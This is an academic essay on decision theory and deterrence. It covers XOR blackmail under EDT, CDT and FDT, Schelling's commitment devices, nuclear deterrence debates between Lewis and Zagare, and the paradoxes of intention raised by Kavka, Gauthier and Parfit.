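EDT and CDT give the same answer to an ordinary blackmailer, but Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a letter that extracts money only from agents who follow EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for strict honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or has termites and will not pay. The letter explains all this. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", because the letter is sent only if exactly one of the statements "she has termites" and "she will pay" is true.

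| | Has termites | Has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter | Letter, and pays $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, and keeps the $1,000 | No letter |

Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor is never wrong. It follows that the homeowner has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. If she follows EDT, she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, not from a hidden desire that she could notice in herself. She would pay even if she knew exactly how she was going to decide.

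An agent who follows CDT refuses to pay, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. An agent who follows FDT also refuses, because a policy of refusing changes only whether the letter comes, not the chance of termites. The two theories still differ on what would have happened if the agent had paid. According to CDT, the same letter would have come to the same infested house, so a perfect predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, no letter would have come. Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT's answer shows what is wrong with the theory, even though it leads to the right act here.

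*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has an earlier version that shows how expensive the mistake can be. An artificial agent gives a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An agent that would pay receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 per cent of the time, and never when there is one. On average it loses $100.2 million, of which $99.6 million is payments and $0.6 million is the cost of scandals. An agent that would refuse loses only the $0.6 million.

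The termite letter also shows that the argument from average winnings can mislead when used carelessly. Among homeowners who received the letter, those who paid are $1,000 poorer and those who refused are $1,000,000 poorer. This comparison makes paying look better than it is, because the predictor chose whom to write to. Among all homeowners, termites are equally common in those who would pay and those who would refuse, and the payers lose some extra money. Anyone who counts only the people with letters, as Schwarz does when he defends paying an ordinary blackmailer, must therefore hold fixed what the act cannot change. Schwarz does this, so his method favours refusal here.

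Calling this case blackmail is misleading. Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* that this is not what people normally mean by the word, and the case doesn't meet the definition used here either, because the sender doesn't threaten to do anything. A homeowner who would refuse to pay even benefits from the letter, since she receives it only if she has termites and so gets a free, reliable warning to call an exterminator.

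### Blackmailers who do not predict

A policy of refusing protects an agent only if it makes the threat less likely. If a blackmailer writes to everyone, payers and refusers are equally likely to hear from her, and e/t is 1. Refusing is then the worse policy, because c is larger than p and a refuser loses c − p more than a payer each time. Heighn accepts this and says that FDT recommends paying a blackmailer who threatens people indiscriminately. The same holds if she chooses her victims by wealth or postcode, unless these correlate with willingness to pay. Everyone who compares acts or policies by their results agrees that paying is better in such cases, so long as refusing has no effect on later threats.

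Whether a blackmailer bothers to predict depends on what a refusal would cost her. In the mechanical case it costs her $1,000,000, so she cannot afford to write to everyone unless more than 99.9 per cent of people would pay. If publishing the information cost her only $10, her condition for sending the letter, r > h/(g + h), would require only a 1 per cent chance of payment. She could then profit from a population in which nearly everybody refuses, and even a target known to refuse 98 times in 100 would be worth a letter.

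The blackmailer's condition for making the threat does not include c, the target's loss from refusing. A target with a policy of refusing can therefore lose everything he has and still fail to deter a blackmailer who has almost nothing to lose.

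## Deterrence: why the threat is not believed and what makes it credible

An attacker can count on a defender who follows CDT not to retaliate, for much the same reason that a blackmailer can count on such an agent to pay.

### The game with numbers

Suppose that an attack lowers the defender's payoff by 100 and that retaliating lowers it by a further 20. The attacker gains 40 if the defender does not retaliate and loses 160 if the defender does. The attacker's payoff comes first in each pair.

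```
Attacker
 |
 |-- holds back ------------------------->  (0, 0)
 |
 '-- attacks
      |
      Defender
       |
       |-- lets the attack stand -------->  (40, -100)
       |
       '-- retaliates ------------------->  (-160, -120)
```

After an attack, the defender loses 100 if it does not retaliate and 120 if it does. Retaliation cannot undo the attack and has no later benefits in this game, so a defender who follows CDT does not retaliate. The attacker predicts this and attacks, regardless of what the defender threatened beforehand.

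A modest chance of retaliation would have prevented the attack. If the attacker expects retaliation with probability r, attacking is worth

40(1 − r) − 160r = 40 − 200r

on average, which is negative once r exceeds 0.2. For the general threat tree, the threshold is g/(g + h). But a defender who follows CDT can no more offer a one-in-five chance of retaliation than a blackmail target can offer a small chance of refusal.

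Daniel Ellsberg, an American strategic analyst, called this threshold the opponent's critical risk. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), he used it to compare American threats against the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, which worked, with those against North Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, which did not. These threats were meant to make an opponent withdraw rather than to deter it, but the arithmetic is the same. The Soviet leaders could remove their missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime. North Vietnam's leaders had far more at stake, so they had to be much surer of punishment before giving in, and they had less reason to believe the threats. In the game above, if the attacker stood to gain 640 instead of 40, the critical risk would rise from 20 to 80 per cent.

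Real attackers differ in what they stand to gain, and many neighbours never think of attacking. Suppose the defender faces a 50 per cent chance of attack if others expect no retaliation, and a 10 per cent chance if they expect it. A defender who never retaliates then loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, while one who always retaliates loses 0.1 × 120 = 12. Retaliation is the better policy as long as it reduces the chance of attack by more than a sixth, here from 50 per cent to below about 41.7. In the mechanical blackmail case, a policy of refusing was better only if it made the threat a thousand times less likely. The requirement is weaker here because retaliating adds only a fifth to the loss from the attack.

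Philosophers disagree about whether retaliating is rational in the one case in ten where the attack comes anyway. Under CDT it is not, but before any attack the defender should accept a loss of up to 38 to make retaliation certain and visible.

### Forfeits, tripwires and machines

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of how to make a threat credible. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) separates two kinds of threat. A shop that threatens to match a rival's price cut may only be announcing what it would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides never has a reason to perform it, but does have a reason to bind themselves to it, because a threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make such a threat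 plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational.

A forfeit is the easiest commitment device to analyse. The defender deposits 25 with a third party, who keeps it if the defender does not retaliate against an attack. Once attacked, the defender would lose 125 in total by not retaliating and 120 by retaliating, so CDT recommends retaliating. Any deposit above 20 would work, and the defender expects never to lose it.

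The deposit may fail to deter because the third party has a reason to renegotiate. It gets nothing if the defender retaliates, so after an attack it would accept 10 to return the deposit. The defender would agree to pay, since losing 110 is better than losing 120. An attacker who foresees this bargain ignores the deposit. Schelling therefore favours third parties who are hard to reach or whose business depends on never renegotiating. He notes that once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment, although they may disagree about how.

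A country can make its threat to retaliate credible by stationing troops where an attack would kill them, because their deaths could not be undone. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes the American forces in Western Europe during the Cold War in this way. They were too weak to defeat the Red Army, but an invasion would have had to destroy them, and an American government could hardly have ignored tens of thousands of its own dead, however little it cared about Europe. The United States had to pay for the troops' upkeep, and the troops would have died if deterrence had failed.

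An attacker can get around a tripwire by advancing in steps too small to set it off. Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the East Germans, then a division to keep order after some border incidents, until West Berlin is cut off and nobody can say when the invasion began. Schelling's answer is to divide the threat as well. A donor who threatens to end all aid over a small misuse of funds is hard to believe. A donor who deducts a little for each misuse is easier to believe, because each deduction is small enough to carry out and the first few make the threat of more believable.

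Cutting off one's own retreat is a simpler form of commitment. In Slantchev's example, two states each decide whether to escalate a crisis without knowing what the other has chosen. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium Slantchev considers most realistic, each escalates 20 per cent of the time and averages −0.2. But if one state first removes its own ability to back down, and the other sees this, the other gives way because −1 is better than −5. The committed state then gets 1, though it gets −5 if its rival has already made the same commitment.

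An automatic system removes the human decision. Many countries' trade rules, for example, automatically impose duties on subsidised imports. But a system sensitive enough to detect every attack will sometimes respond to a false alarm, such as a falling satellite. If a false alarm would start a war in which the defender loses 10,000, a 0.38 per cent chance of a false alarm cancels the gain of 38 from deterrence.

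The United States faced this problem when it kept nuclear bombers in the air. Slantchev explains that under the fail-safe procedure, bombers flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This protected against accidents by returning the decision to a person, but an automatic system is supposed to keep that decision out of human hands.

Delegation gives the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling says an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. During the Cold War there were serious proposals to let West Germany control nuclear weapons on its soil, on the grounds that Germans would be more willing than Americans to use them against an invading army. But the defender then has to accept the delegate's judgement, including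 any mistakes. The opponent may also not believe that the delegation is real. Slantchev suggests that a dictator might never believe that Congress binds an American president.

### Leaving something to chance

Some threats are hard to believe because they are so large. Slantchev doubts that the Soviet Union would have believed a threat to destroy Moscow, a city of ten million, over the invasion of a country of one million. Schelling suggests threatening a chance of disaster instead. For example, someone who has only a grenade when tear gas would be enough can threaten a suitable probability that the grenade will go off.

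In the deterrence game, a device that retaliates 25 per cent of the time would still stop an attacker whose critical risk is 20 per cent. If the attacker attacked anyway, the defender would lose 105 on average instead of 120. This reduces the loss the defender risks by committing, but the defender must still set up the device before the attack.

Chance is more useful during the crisis, because running a risk may then cause the opponent to withdraw. In Slantchev's model, a challenger has already escalated, and the defender can give way or resist. If the defender resists and the challenger presses on, war follows with probability w, and the defender gives in with probability 1 − w. Winning is worth 10 to either side and giving way −10. War is worth −15 to the defender and to a weak challenger, but only −5 to a tough one.

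A weak challenger who presses on expects 10 − 25w, so it withdraws if w is above 0.8. A tough challenger always presses on. If the defender thinks the challenger is tough with probability x, resisting is worth 10 − x(20 + 5w), which is better than giving way when

w < 4(1 − x)/x.

A defender who is 83 per cent confident that the challenger is tough will not risk certain war. But an 81 per cent risk of war is just low enough for the defender to accept and still high enough to frighten off a weak challenger. CDT can recommend taking this risk because resisting may change what the challenger does next. This helps only a little, though. If the only alternative to giving way is certain war, the defender resists when their confidence that the challenger is tough is below 80 per cent, and a well-chosen risk raises this limit only to about 83 per cent.

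The risk must also be one that neither side can remove at the last moment. *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, traces the whole strategy to the assumption that war may well start without anyone deciding on it. If leaders can always stop in time, the opponent has nothing to fear from chance and again has no reason to believe the threat.

### Reputation

Retaliating may also protect the defender against later attackers. Under CDT, this benefit counts like any other effect. Suppose attackers leave a defender alone if she always retaliates, but expect that she will never retaliate if she has once failed to. If each encounter is followed by another with probability d, retaliating loses her 20 now and saves her 100d/(1 − d) later on average, so it is worthwhile whenever d is above one sixth.

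The argument breaks down if everyone knows which encounter will be the last. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in twenty towns, each with one local business that might open a competing shop. The chain would like a reputation for starting price wars, but each price war costs it more than sharing the market. In the twentieth town it has no later rival to deter, so it shares. Everyone knows this in advance, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last rival, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so by backward induction the chain never fights and all twenty rivals enter. Selten accepted the logic but found the conclusion hard to believe, and said that in the chain's position he would fight in the early towns. He called this the chain store paradox.

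David Kreps and Robert Wilson answered in 1982 that a little doubt about the chain's motives restores its reputation. Their reasoning also applies to a defender who faces a series of attackers, each of whom sees what happened to the earlier ones. The attackers think there is a small chance that the defender enjoys retaliating. With the payoffs above, the last attacker holds back only if they think that chance is at least 20 per cent, since an ordinary defender won't retaliate when there are no later attackers to deter.

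An ordinary defender who faces two attackers in turn has a reason to retaliate against the first: to look vengeful to the second. Suppose the attackers initially think there is a 4 per cent chance that the defender is vengeful. For retaliation to raise that suspicion to 20 per cent, the overall probability of retaliation must have been 4/20, or 20 per cent. This equals the first attacker's critical risk, so an initial suspicion of 4 per cent is enough to deter the first attacker. With each further attacker, the required initial suspicion falls by a factor of five.

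| Attackers still to come | Suspicion needed to stop the next one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.032% |

If twenty potential attackers move in turn and think there is one chance in a thousand that the defender is vengeful, the first sixteen hold back. The seventeenth attacks, and a defender who is not vengeful retaliates about one time in eight. This defender follows CDT throughout and usually never has to retaliate to keep a reputation for vengeance.

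Reputation can make a threat credible only if there will be later attackers, they can see what the defender did, and they think the earlier case is relevant to their own. Slantchev adds that the defender has to care enough about the future, and considers all these conditions difficult to meet. A state that expects an attack to destroy it can't use reputation at all.

### A taste for revenge

Kreps and Wilson's ordinary defender benefits from being mistaken for a vengeful one. A defender who values revenge at more than 20 does not need anyone to make that mistake, because retaliating after an attack is the defender's best act under CDT.

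The economist Robert Frank gave an everyday example in 1988. Smith wants Jones's $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back only by spending a day in court, which would cost him $300 in lost earnings. If Jones cares only about money, Smith can safely take the briefcase. If Smith knows that Jones would be furious enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps the briefcase without losing a day's earnings. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had argued in 1987 that emotions such as anger can guarantee threats in this way, and that gratitude can do the same for promises.

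People who lack the emotion have a reason to fake it, so others need some way to tell. Frank thought that faces, voices and blushes often give people away because they are hard to control. Schelling remarks that pretending to be vengeful probably works best for those who really are. Richard Nixon once told Henry Kissinger that it would help if the Soviet Union and North Vietnam thought he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons, but according to Slantchev, the ploy didn't work.

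An agent also can't acquire such a desire just by seeing that it would be useful. Schwarz suggests it could instead come from whoever or whatever shapes the agent. Evolution could have favoured pride and anger in creatures that otherwise choose as CDT recommends, and an engineer could build a vengeful machine. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), Lewis suggests that vengefulness, at least in people, comes together with loyalty, since we would hardly say that someone loved their country if they had no wish to harm its enemies.

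Like the pride that protects a blackmail target, a desire for revenge is inflexible. A vengeful defender loses the extra 20 every time deterrence fails, and may also lose it after an accident or when an enemy is trying to provoke a fight. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of attack, the loss from useless retaliation averages only 2. It would be much higher for someone living among people too reckless to be frightened.

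### Devices for the target

A target of blackmail can also use most of these devices to make refusal credible. Schelling describes trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the locks, and bank vaults with time locks that the staff can't open early. Police forces issue numbered traffic tickets that can't be erased, so once an officer has written down the licence number, it is too late for the driver to threaten him. In each case, the person facing the threat has visibly lost the power to give in.

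Insurance, obstinacy and pride help a target much as they help a defender. A target can also be impossible to reach. Schelling suggests, not very seriously, that a law confining a kidnap victim's family and friends would make it hard for kidnappers to collect a ransom. Someone with a guilty secret can reveal it before anyone threatens to.

Forfeits have to be far larger in the mechanical blackmail case than in the deterrence game. Refusing costs the target $999,000 more than paying the blackmailer, so refusal becomes the better act only if paying would forfeit a deposit larger than that. The deposit protects only $1,000. The target also has to trust the third party with the deposit, and the blackmailer has to notice it.

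A commitment's timing matters as much as its strength, because the other side must learn of the commitment before acting. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will respond automatically to a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, but it has not yet told the Americans, so the machine deters nobody. A blackmail target who destroys his means of payment after the blackmailer has started her program also acts too late. Schelling says that the time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the other side is committed to its threat. If two people bargain by letter and each signs a binding final offer before receiving the other's, they may be bound to incompatible demands.

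### Whether nuclear deterrence has this structure

Lewis argued that nuclear retaliation is a bogus example of the deterrence game because no commander could ever know that retaliation would be useless. It can look like the clearest real example because, once an attack has destroyed the country, a counterattack seems to add only more deaths.

Lewis thought that after a large nuclear attack, launching some kind of counterattack might well be a commander's best gamble. The commander would know that there had been many explosions, and probably roughly where some of them were. He would not know how much of the country would survive, which way the winds were carrying the fallout, or whether hunger and disease would kill more people than the blasts. The enemy would still have some weapons left. A counterattack might destroy them, stop the war or keep the enemy from dominating whatever came afterwards.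 It might also provoke another attack, or kill huge numbers of people for nothing.

Lewis denies that the defender knows the game's last two payoffs. Suppose retaliating lowers the defender's payoff by 20 but has some chance of preventing a further loss of 200. If that chance is above 10 per cent, CDT recommends retaliating, and the threat is credible without a machine, forfeit or thirst for revenge.

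Lewis concludes that, to deter an enemy, it is enough to intend a counterattack only if, and only so far as, it would be right. Even a strike aimed solely at the enemy's remaining weapons would do terrible damage around them, and the enemy can't be sure that angry leaders would keep to their intentions. The argument is plausible given how much an attacker could lose. If retaliation would make the attacker lose a thousand times what the attack could gain, attacking isn't worthwhile once the chance of retaliation exceeds about 0.1 per cent.

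The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Anthony Kenny objected that the whole system still rests on a final threat. If the enemy fired everything it had, they argued, the other side would intend to do the same, purely out of vengeance. Lewis replied that the side under attack could not tell that the enemy had fired everything, so its commander would still be acting in the hope of saving something. Lewis knew that American planners had prepared "massive attack options", but he did not infer that anyone intended to use them, since the plans frightened the enemy either way.

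Lewis was building on McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. On Lewis's account, Bundy held that the great safeguard against nuclear adventures is all sides' vivid awareness of how little anyone knows about what would happen in a nuclear war. Both men attributed to uncertainty much of the deterrent effect that Schelling attributed to deliberate commitment.

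The political scientist Frank Zagare is less confident that fear of nuclear weapons is enough. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* counts Bundy among the theorists who think that possessing such weapons all but guarantees peace. Zagare calls a threat *capable* if carrying it out would leave the threatened side worse off than if that side had never acted, and *credible* if carrying it out would be rational. He objects that many earlier theorists assumed states are rational when being deterred but irrational when threatening mutual destruction. He instead requires every player to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points that play may never reach, as backward induction does in the game above.

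On these definitions, Lewis is arguing that nuclear threats are credible after all. But Zagare also argues that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. He adds a third move, in which a challenger who meets resistance can fight or back down. If war is the worst outcome for both sides, the challenger would back down. The defender therefore resists, and the challenger, foreseeing this, makes no demand. Peace holds even though neither side's threat to fight is credible. If the challenger instead prefers fighting to backing down, with everything else the same, the defender gives way and deterrence fails. So the defender's safety can depend more on the challenger's preferences than on the defender's own.

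Lewis says the United States deterred Stalin with an arsenal that was puny by the standards of 1984. In Zagare's theory, though, a state that is content with the status quo won't attack whether or not anyone threatens it. Zagare cites Robert Jervis's remark that theories based on the balance of power can't explain why the United States has not conquered Canada. Unless Stalin would otherwise have attacked, his restraint isn't evidence that the threat worked.

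Credibility can also affect how much force a challenger uses. In the usual model of nuclear brinkmanship, the balance of military strength hardly matters. The political scientist Robert Powell modified that model so that a challenger can use more force, but only by running a greater risk of escalation. In his model, the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less force the challenger uses.

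The solved game is most realistic when one country promises to fight for another. Lewis's commander has his own country to save, but an American president who answered an attack on a distant ally might put American cities at risk. Lewis said that a nuclear power that limited the scope of its threats need not worry about credibility, and was slightly less sure about wider threats. Zagare, who helped to develop the theory he defends, reports that Vesna Danilovic's study of such cases found that a state's interests in the region predicted success much better than the kind of tactics Schelling recommended. If that is right, a state with little reason to fight for an ally can't expect to compensate with clever commitments.

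## Whether to act on an intention that was useful to have

A defender who has no forfeit, tripwire or thirst for revenge can still try to deter attackers by intending to retaliate. If they can tell what she intends, the intention may keep them away. But if one attacks anyway, retaliating only adds to the damage. So it can be best to form an intention even though carrying it out would make things worse. Philosophers call this the paradox of deterrence.

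### Kavka's conditions

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gave the paradox its standard form. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and that fears spies or leaks would expose a bluff. An agent is in what Kavka calls a special deterrent situation when he believes, reasonably and correctly, that four conditions hold:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if someone commits it.
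2. This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The first condition rules out bluffing. Kavka admits that a bluff is usually worth trying, so few real cases meet this condition. The second and third conditions ensure that the small risk of having to retaliate is worth taking.

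Kavka argues that in such a case it is right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts a principle most moral philosophers had taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks the principle seems obvious because intentions normally matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the intended act never takes place.

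Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention. Such an agent would think the reasons against retaliating were decisive, and nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they have decisive reason not to do. To protect his country, he would have to make himself a worse person, perhaps through re-education. Kavka compares him to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. A defender who can't delegate retaliation to a machine or a more vengeful person can delegate it to his future self by changing his character.

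Kavka's version of the paradox is mainly about morality, but a parallel version is about what serves an agent's ends. According to *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the two coincide when the ends are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them inefficiently. The argument that followed was mostly about rationality.

### The toxin puzzle

Five years later, *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presented a similar case that doesn't involve war or morality. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after you are paid.

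Forming this intention is hard, even though you would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. By tomorrow afternoon you will know whether you have the money, and drinking the toxin can't affect that, so you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, you don't really intend to drink. The billionaire's terms forbid you to give yourself a reason, such as by hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, or by signing a contract that would in that case give everything you own to your least favourite political party. They also forbid hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

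The scanner detects what you intend, whereas Newcomb's predictor forecasts what you will do. Someone who intended to drink and then changed their mind would keep the million, and the scanner would still have been right. Kavka also rules out evidence that might lead a follower of EDT to drink, by stipulating that either nobody has received the offer before or past winners drank the toxin less often than past losers.

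Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, because our reasons for acting constrain our intentions, just as evidence constrains our beliefs. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it, so you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty.

Some philosophers have disputed this explanation, arguing that the obstacle is a belief, because you can't intend to do something that you don't expect even to try to do. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* replies that this isn't the ultimate explanation either. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele tries to construct an agent who could win the money, a man named Ted, whom he calls "a bizarre fellow". Kavka himself allows an exception for people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves.

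If Kavka is right, an agent who follows CDT has a further problem. Under CDT she should form the intention if she can, because forming it would have excellent effects. But she knows that under CDT she won't drink, so she can't form it. A defender who knows that she wouldn't retaliate is in the same position.

### Gauthier's argument from intention to act

In a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, the philosopher David Gauthier agreed that rational intentions and rational acts go together, but drew the opposite conclusion about retaliation. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, whose core is this:

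1. Intending to retaliate gives the defender the best prospects, so it is rational to form that intention.
2. It is impossible to rationally intend an act that would be irrational.
3. So if the attack comes, it is rational to retaliate.

Stated so briefly, the argument seems to infer that retaliation is rational from the fact that it would be useful for retaliation to be rational. Gauthier supported it with the view that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was best to adopt. He argued that someone who looks for the best act on every occasion can't deter anybody, and would do better to choose her dispositions by their effects and then act on them. She may reconsider if circumstances differ from what she foresaw, but if the threat fails, that doesn't count, because she took that risk into account when she made it.

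MacIntosh reports an objection by Mark Vorobej that uses Gauthier's own test. The best disposition to have is retaliatory before an attack but non-retaliatory after it, so an agent who acts on the best disposition available won't retaliate. By step 2, she then can't rationally intend to retaliate. Gauthier could answer that it is best to be someone who keeps to old dispositions, since otherwise nobody would fear her. But MacIntosh points out that after the attack it is no longer best to be that kind of person, so the same problem arises again.

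### Two acts and two verdicts

Lewis rejected step 2. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, each with its own effects. If the first does good and the second does harm, the defender should form the intention but not retaliate. Unfortunately for her, forming the intention may cause her to retaliate. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Lewis answered that his two opposed judgements were consistent because they were about different acts.

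Lewis thinks that an officer who has sincerely resolved to take part in useless retaliation has done the best thing for his country, but is also ready to commit a massacre. He calls such a man a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single verdict on him unless there is a Last Judgement.

Parfit adds in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that a deterrent policy doesn't require retaliation, because the defender's intention is what frightens the attacker. If the policy works, she never retaliates, and any retaliation is an unwelcome side effect. Someone can accept a policy because its benefits outweigh its side effects without approving of the side effects.

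This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain how a defender who accepts both of Lewis's verdicts could form the intention. Lewis considers this difficulty in a footnote. To implant an intention in yourself, you would have to implant something that would motivate you to carry it out, which would be a desire. Carrying out the intention would then satisfy one of your desires, so it might seem rational after all. Lewis replies that if the new desire didn't fit with the rest, the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it wouldn't serve your desires as a whole.

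### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

Parfit agrees with Lewis that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, which he calls *rational irrationality*. He tests Gauthier's view by asking exactly which dispositions are supposed to make acts rational.

Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it in the reasonable belief that acquiring it would make your life go better. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and has become disposed to carry out every threat he makes, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore every threat, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's principle, it is rational for the second man to keep the coconut,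 though he knows that this will kill him.

Gauthier at first accepted this result, but later revised his principle. Under the revised principle, it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. The threat-ignorer no longer has that reason once the bomber has made his fatal threat. Parfit therefore adds to the example that the disposition once saved the man's life, by stopping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. He has lived longer because he acquired it, so the revised principle again implies that he should die rather than hand over the coconut. In case death seems better than slavery, Parfit also adds a rescue party that lands on the beach, so the man would soon be free if he handed over the coconut.

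Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now try to lose his disposition. Parfit argues that if it is irrational to keep the disposition, it can hardly be rational to die by acting on it.

On a third version, which avoids the coconut counterexample, it is rational to act on a disposition if having it *now* makes your life go better. Parfit objects with a case adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has a reason to leave. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

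Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is mad. Parfit then changes the case so that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, which means the beatings and the burning achieve nothing. They still result from a state that it is best for the man to be in, and on the third version that makes them rational.

The third version also fails to support the claim Gauthier most wanted to defend, that it is rational to keep agreements. Being trustworthy helps you while other people are deciding whether to deal with you. Once they have done their part, you would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break your word, if you can do it quickly and in secret.

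Gauthier also argued more generally that we would do better believing his theory than believing the ordinary theory of self-interest. Parfit says that to show his theory is true, Gauthier would also need the premise that if it is in our interests to believe certain acts are rational, then they are. But a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The reward wouldn't make that belief true, and Gauthier himself accepted that a demon could make it worthwhile to hold false beliefs about rationality.

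An early form of the argument relied on the claim that, according to the theory of self-interest, people should adopt Gauthier's theory. Shelly Kagan observed that this claim couldn't support Gauthier's theory. The two theories are incompatible, so if the theory of self-interest is true, Gauthier's is false. If the theory of self-interest is false, its implications about what people should believe don't matter.

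The drugged man is a less damaging example for Gauthier's view than the threat-ignorer. Gauthier could say that only ways of *deliberating* make acts rational, and a man who burns what he wants to preserve is hardly deliberating. The threat-ignorer does deliberate, and he knows how keeping the coconut will harm him.

### Assurances kept and threats abandoned

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew much of his defence of deterrence. His main example is instead a harvest. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together each time than by working alone. The neighbour will help first only if she believes the farmer will help her in return. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about her.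 Once she has helped him, helping her would only make him worse off.

If the farmer judges each act by its effects from then on, he won't return the help. Knowing this, he can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will, so he harvests alone. Gauthier argues that the farmer should judge his whole course of action instead. Giving the assurance, receiving help and returning it is better for him than harvesting alone. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be better still, but he can't *choose* that combination, since an assurance he planned to break wouldn't be sincere.

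On the new account, an agent who has sincerely declared an intention should consider only acts that fit it, as long as carrying it out leaves her better off than if she had never formed it. The farmer meets this condition, and so does the person offered the toxin, who ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness. Gauthier points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth at eight, if this would win the money. He concludes that it must be rational to get the money with less trouble, by deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it.

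If a threat fails, the agent can't justify carrying it out by saying that he is better off for having made it. Gauthier describes two farms that share a lane to the public road. The owner of the farther farm proposes to stop helping with the lane's upkeep, expecting the nearer farmer to maintain it alone. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin, which would hurt both of them. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having no usable lane. He is therefore worse off for having made the threat, so he can't justify carrying it out this way. If he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat at all.

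An assurance is meant to get the neighbour's help, and she has already given it by the time the farmer must decide whether to keep his word, so he knows that his plan worked. A threat is meant to make carrying it out unnecessary, so a farmer who must decide whether to ruin the lane knows that his plan failed.

In 1984 Gauthier thought this news didn't matter. He held that if the threat was a good gamble when the agent made it, and she still thinks her estimate of the odds was right, she should carry it out. He now objects that she made the threat because she believed it was her best course, and she has since learned that it wasn't, so carrying it out would mean disregarding what she knows.

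This change also rules out some harmless assurances. Suppose joint harvesting is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, nothing if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him.

An unconditional assurance would give the farmer 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average, which is better than 5. But if his luck was bad, honouring it would leave him with nothing, and he would have been better off giving no assurance. So the only promise he can sincerely make is to help if his luck is good. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, so she prefers her 9. They both harvest alone, although an unconditional assurance he could be relied on to keep would have made both better off on average.

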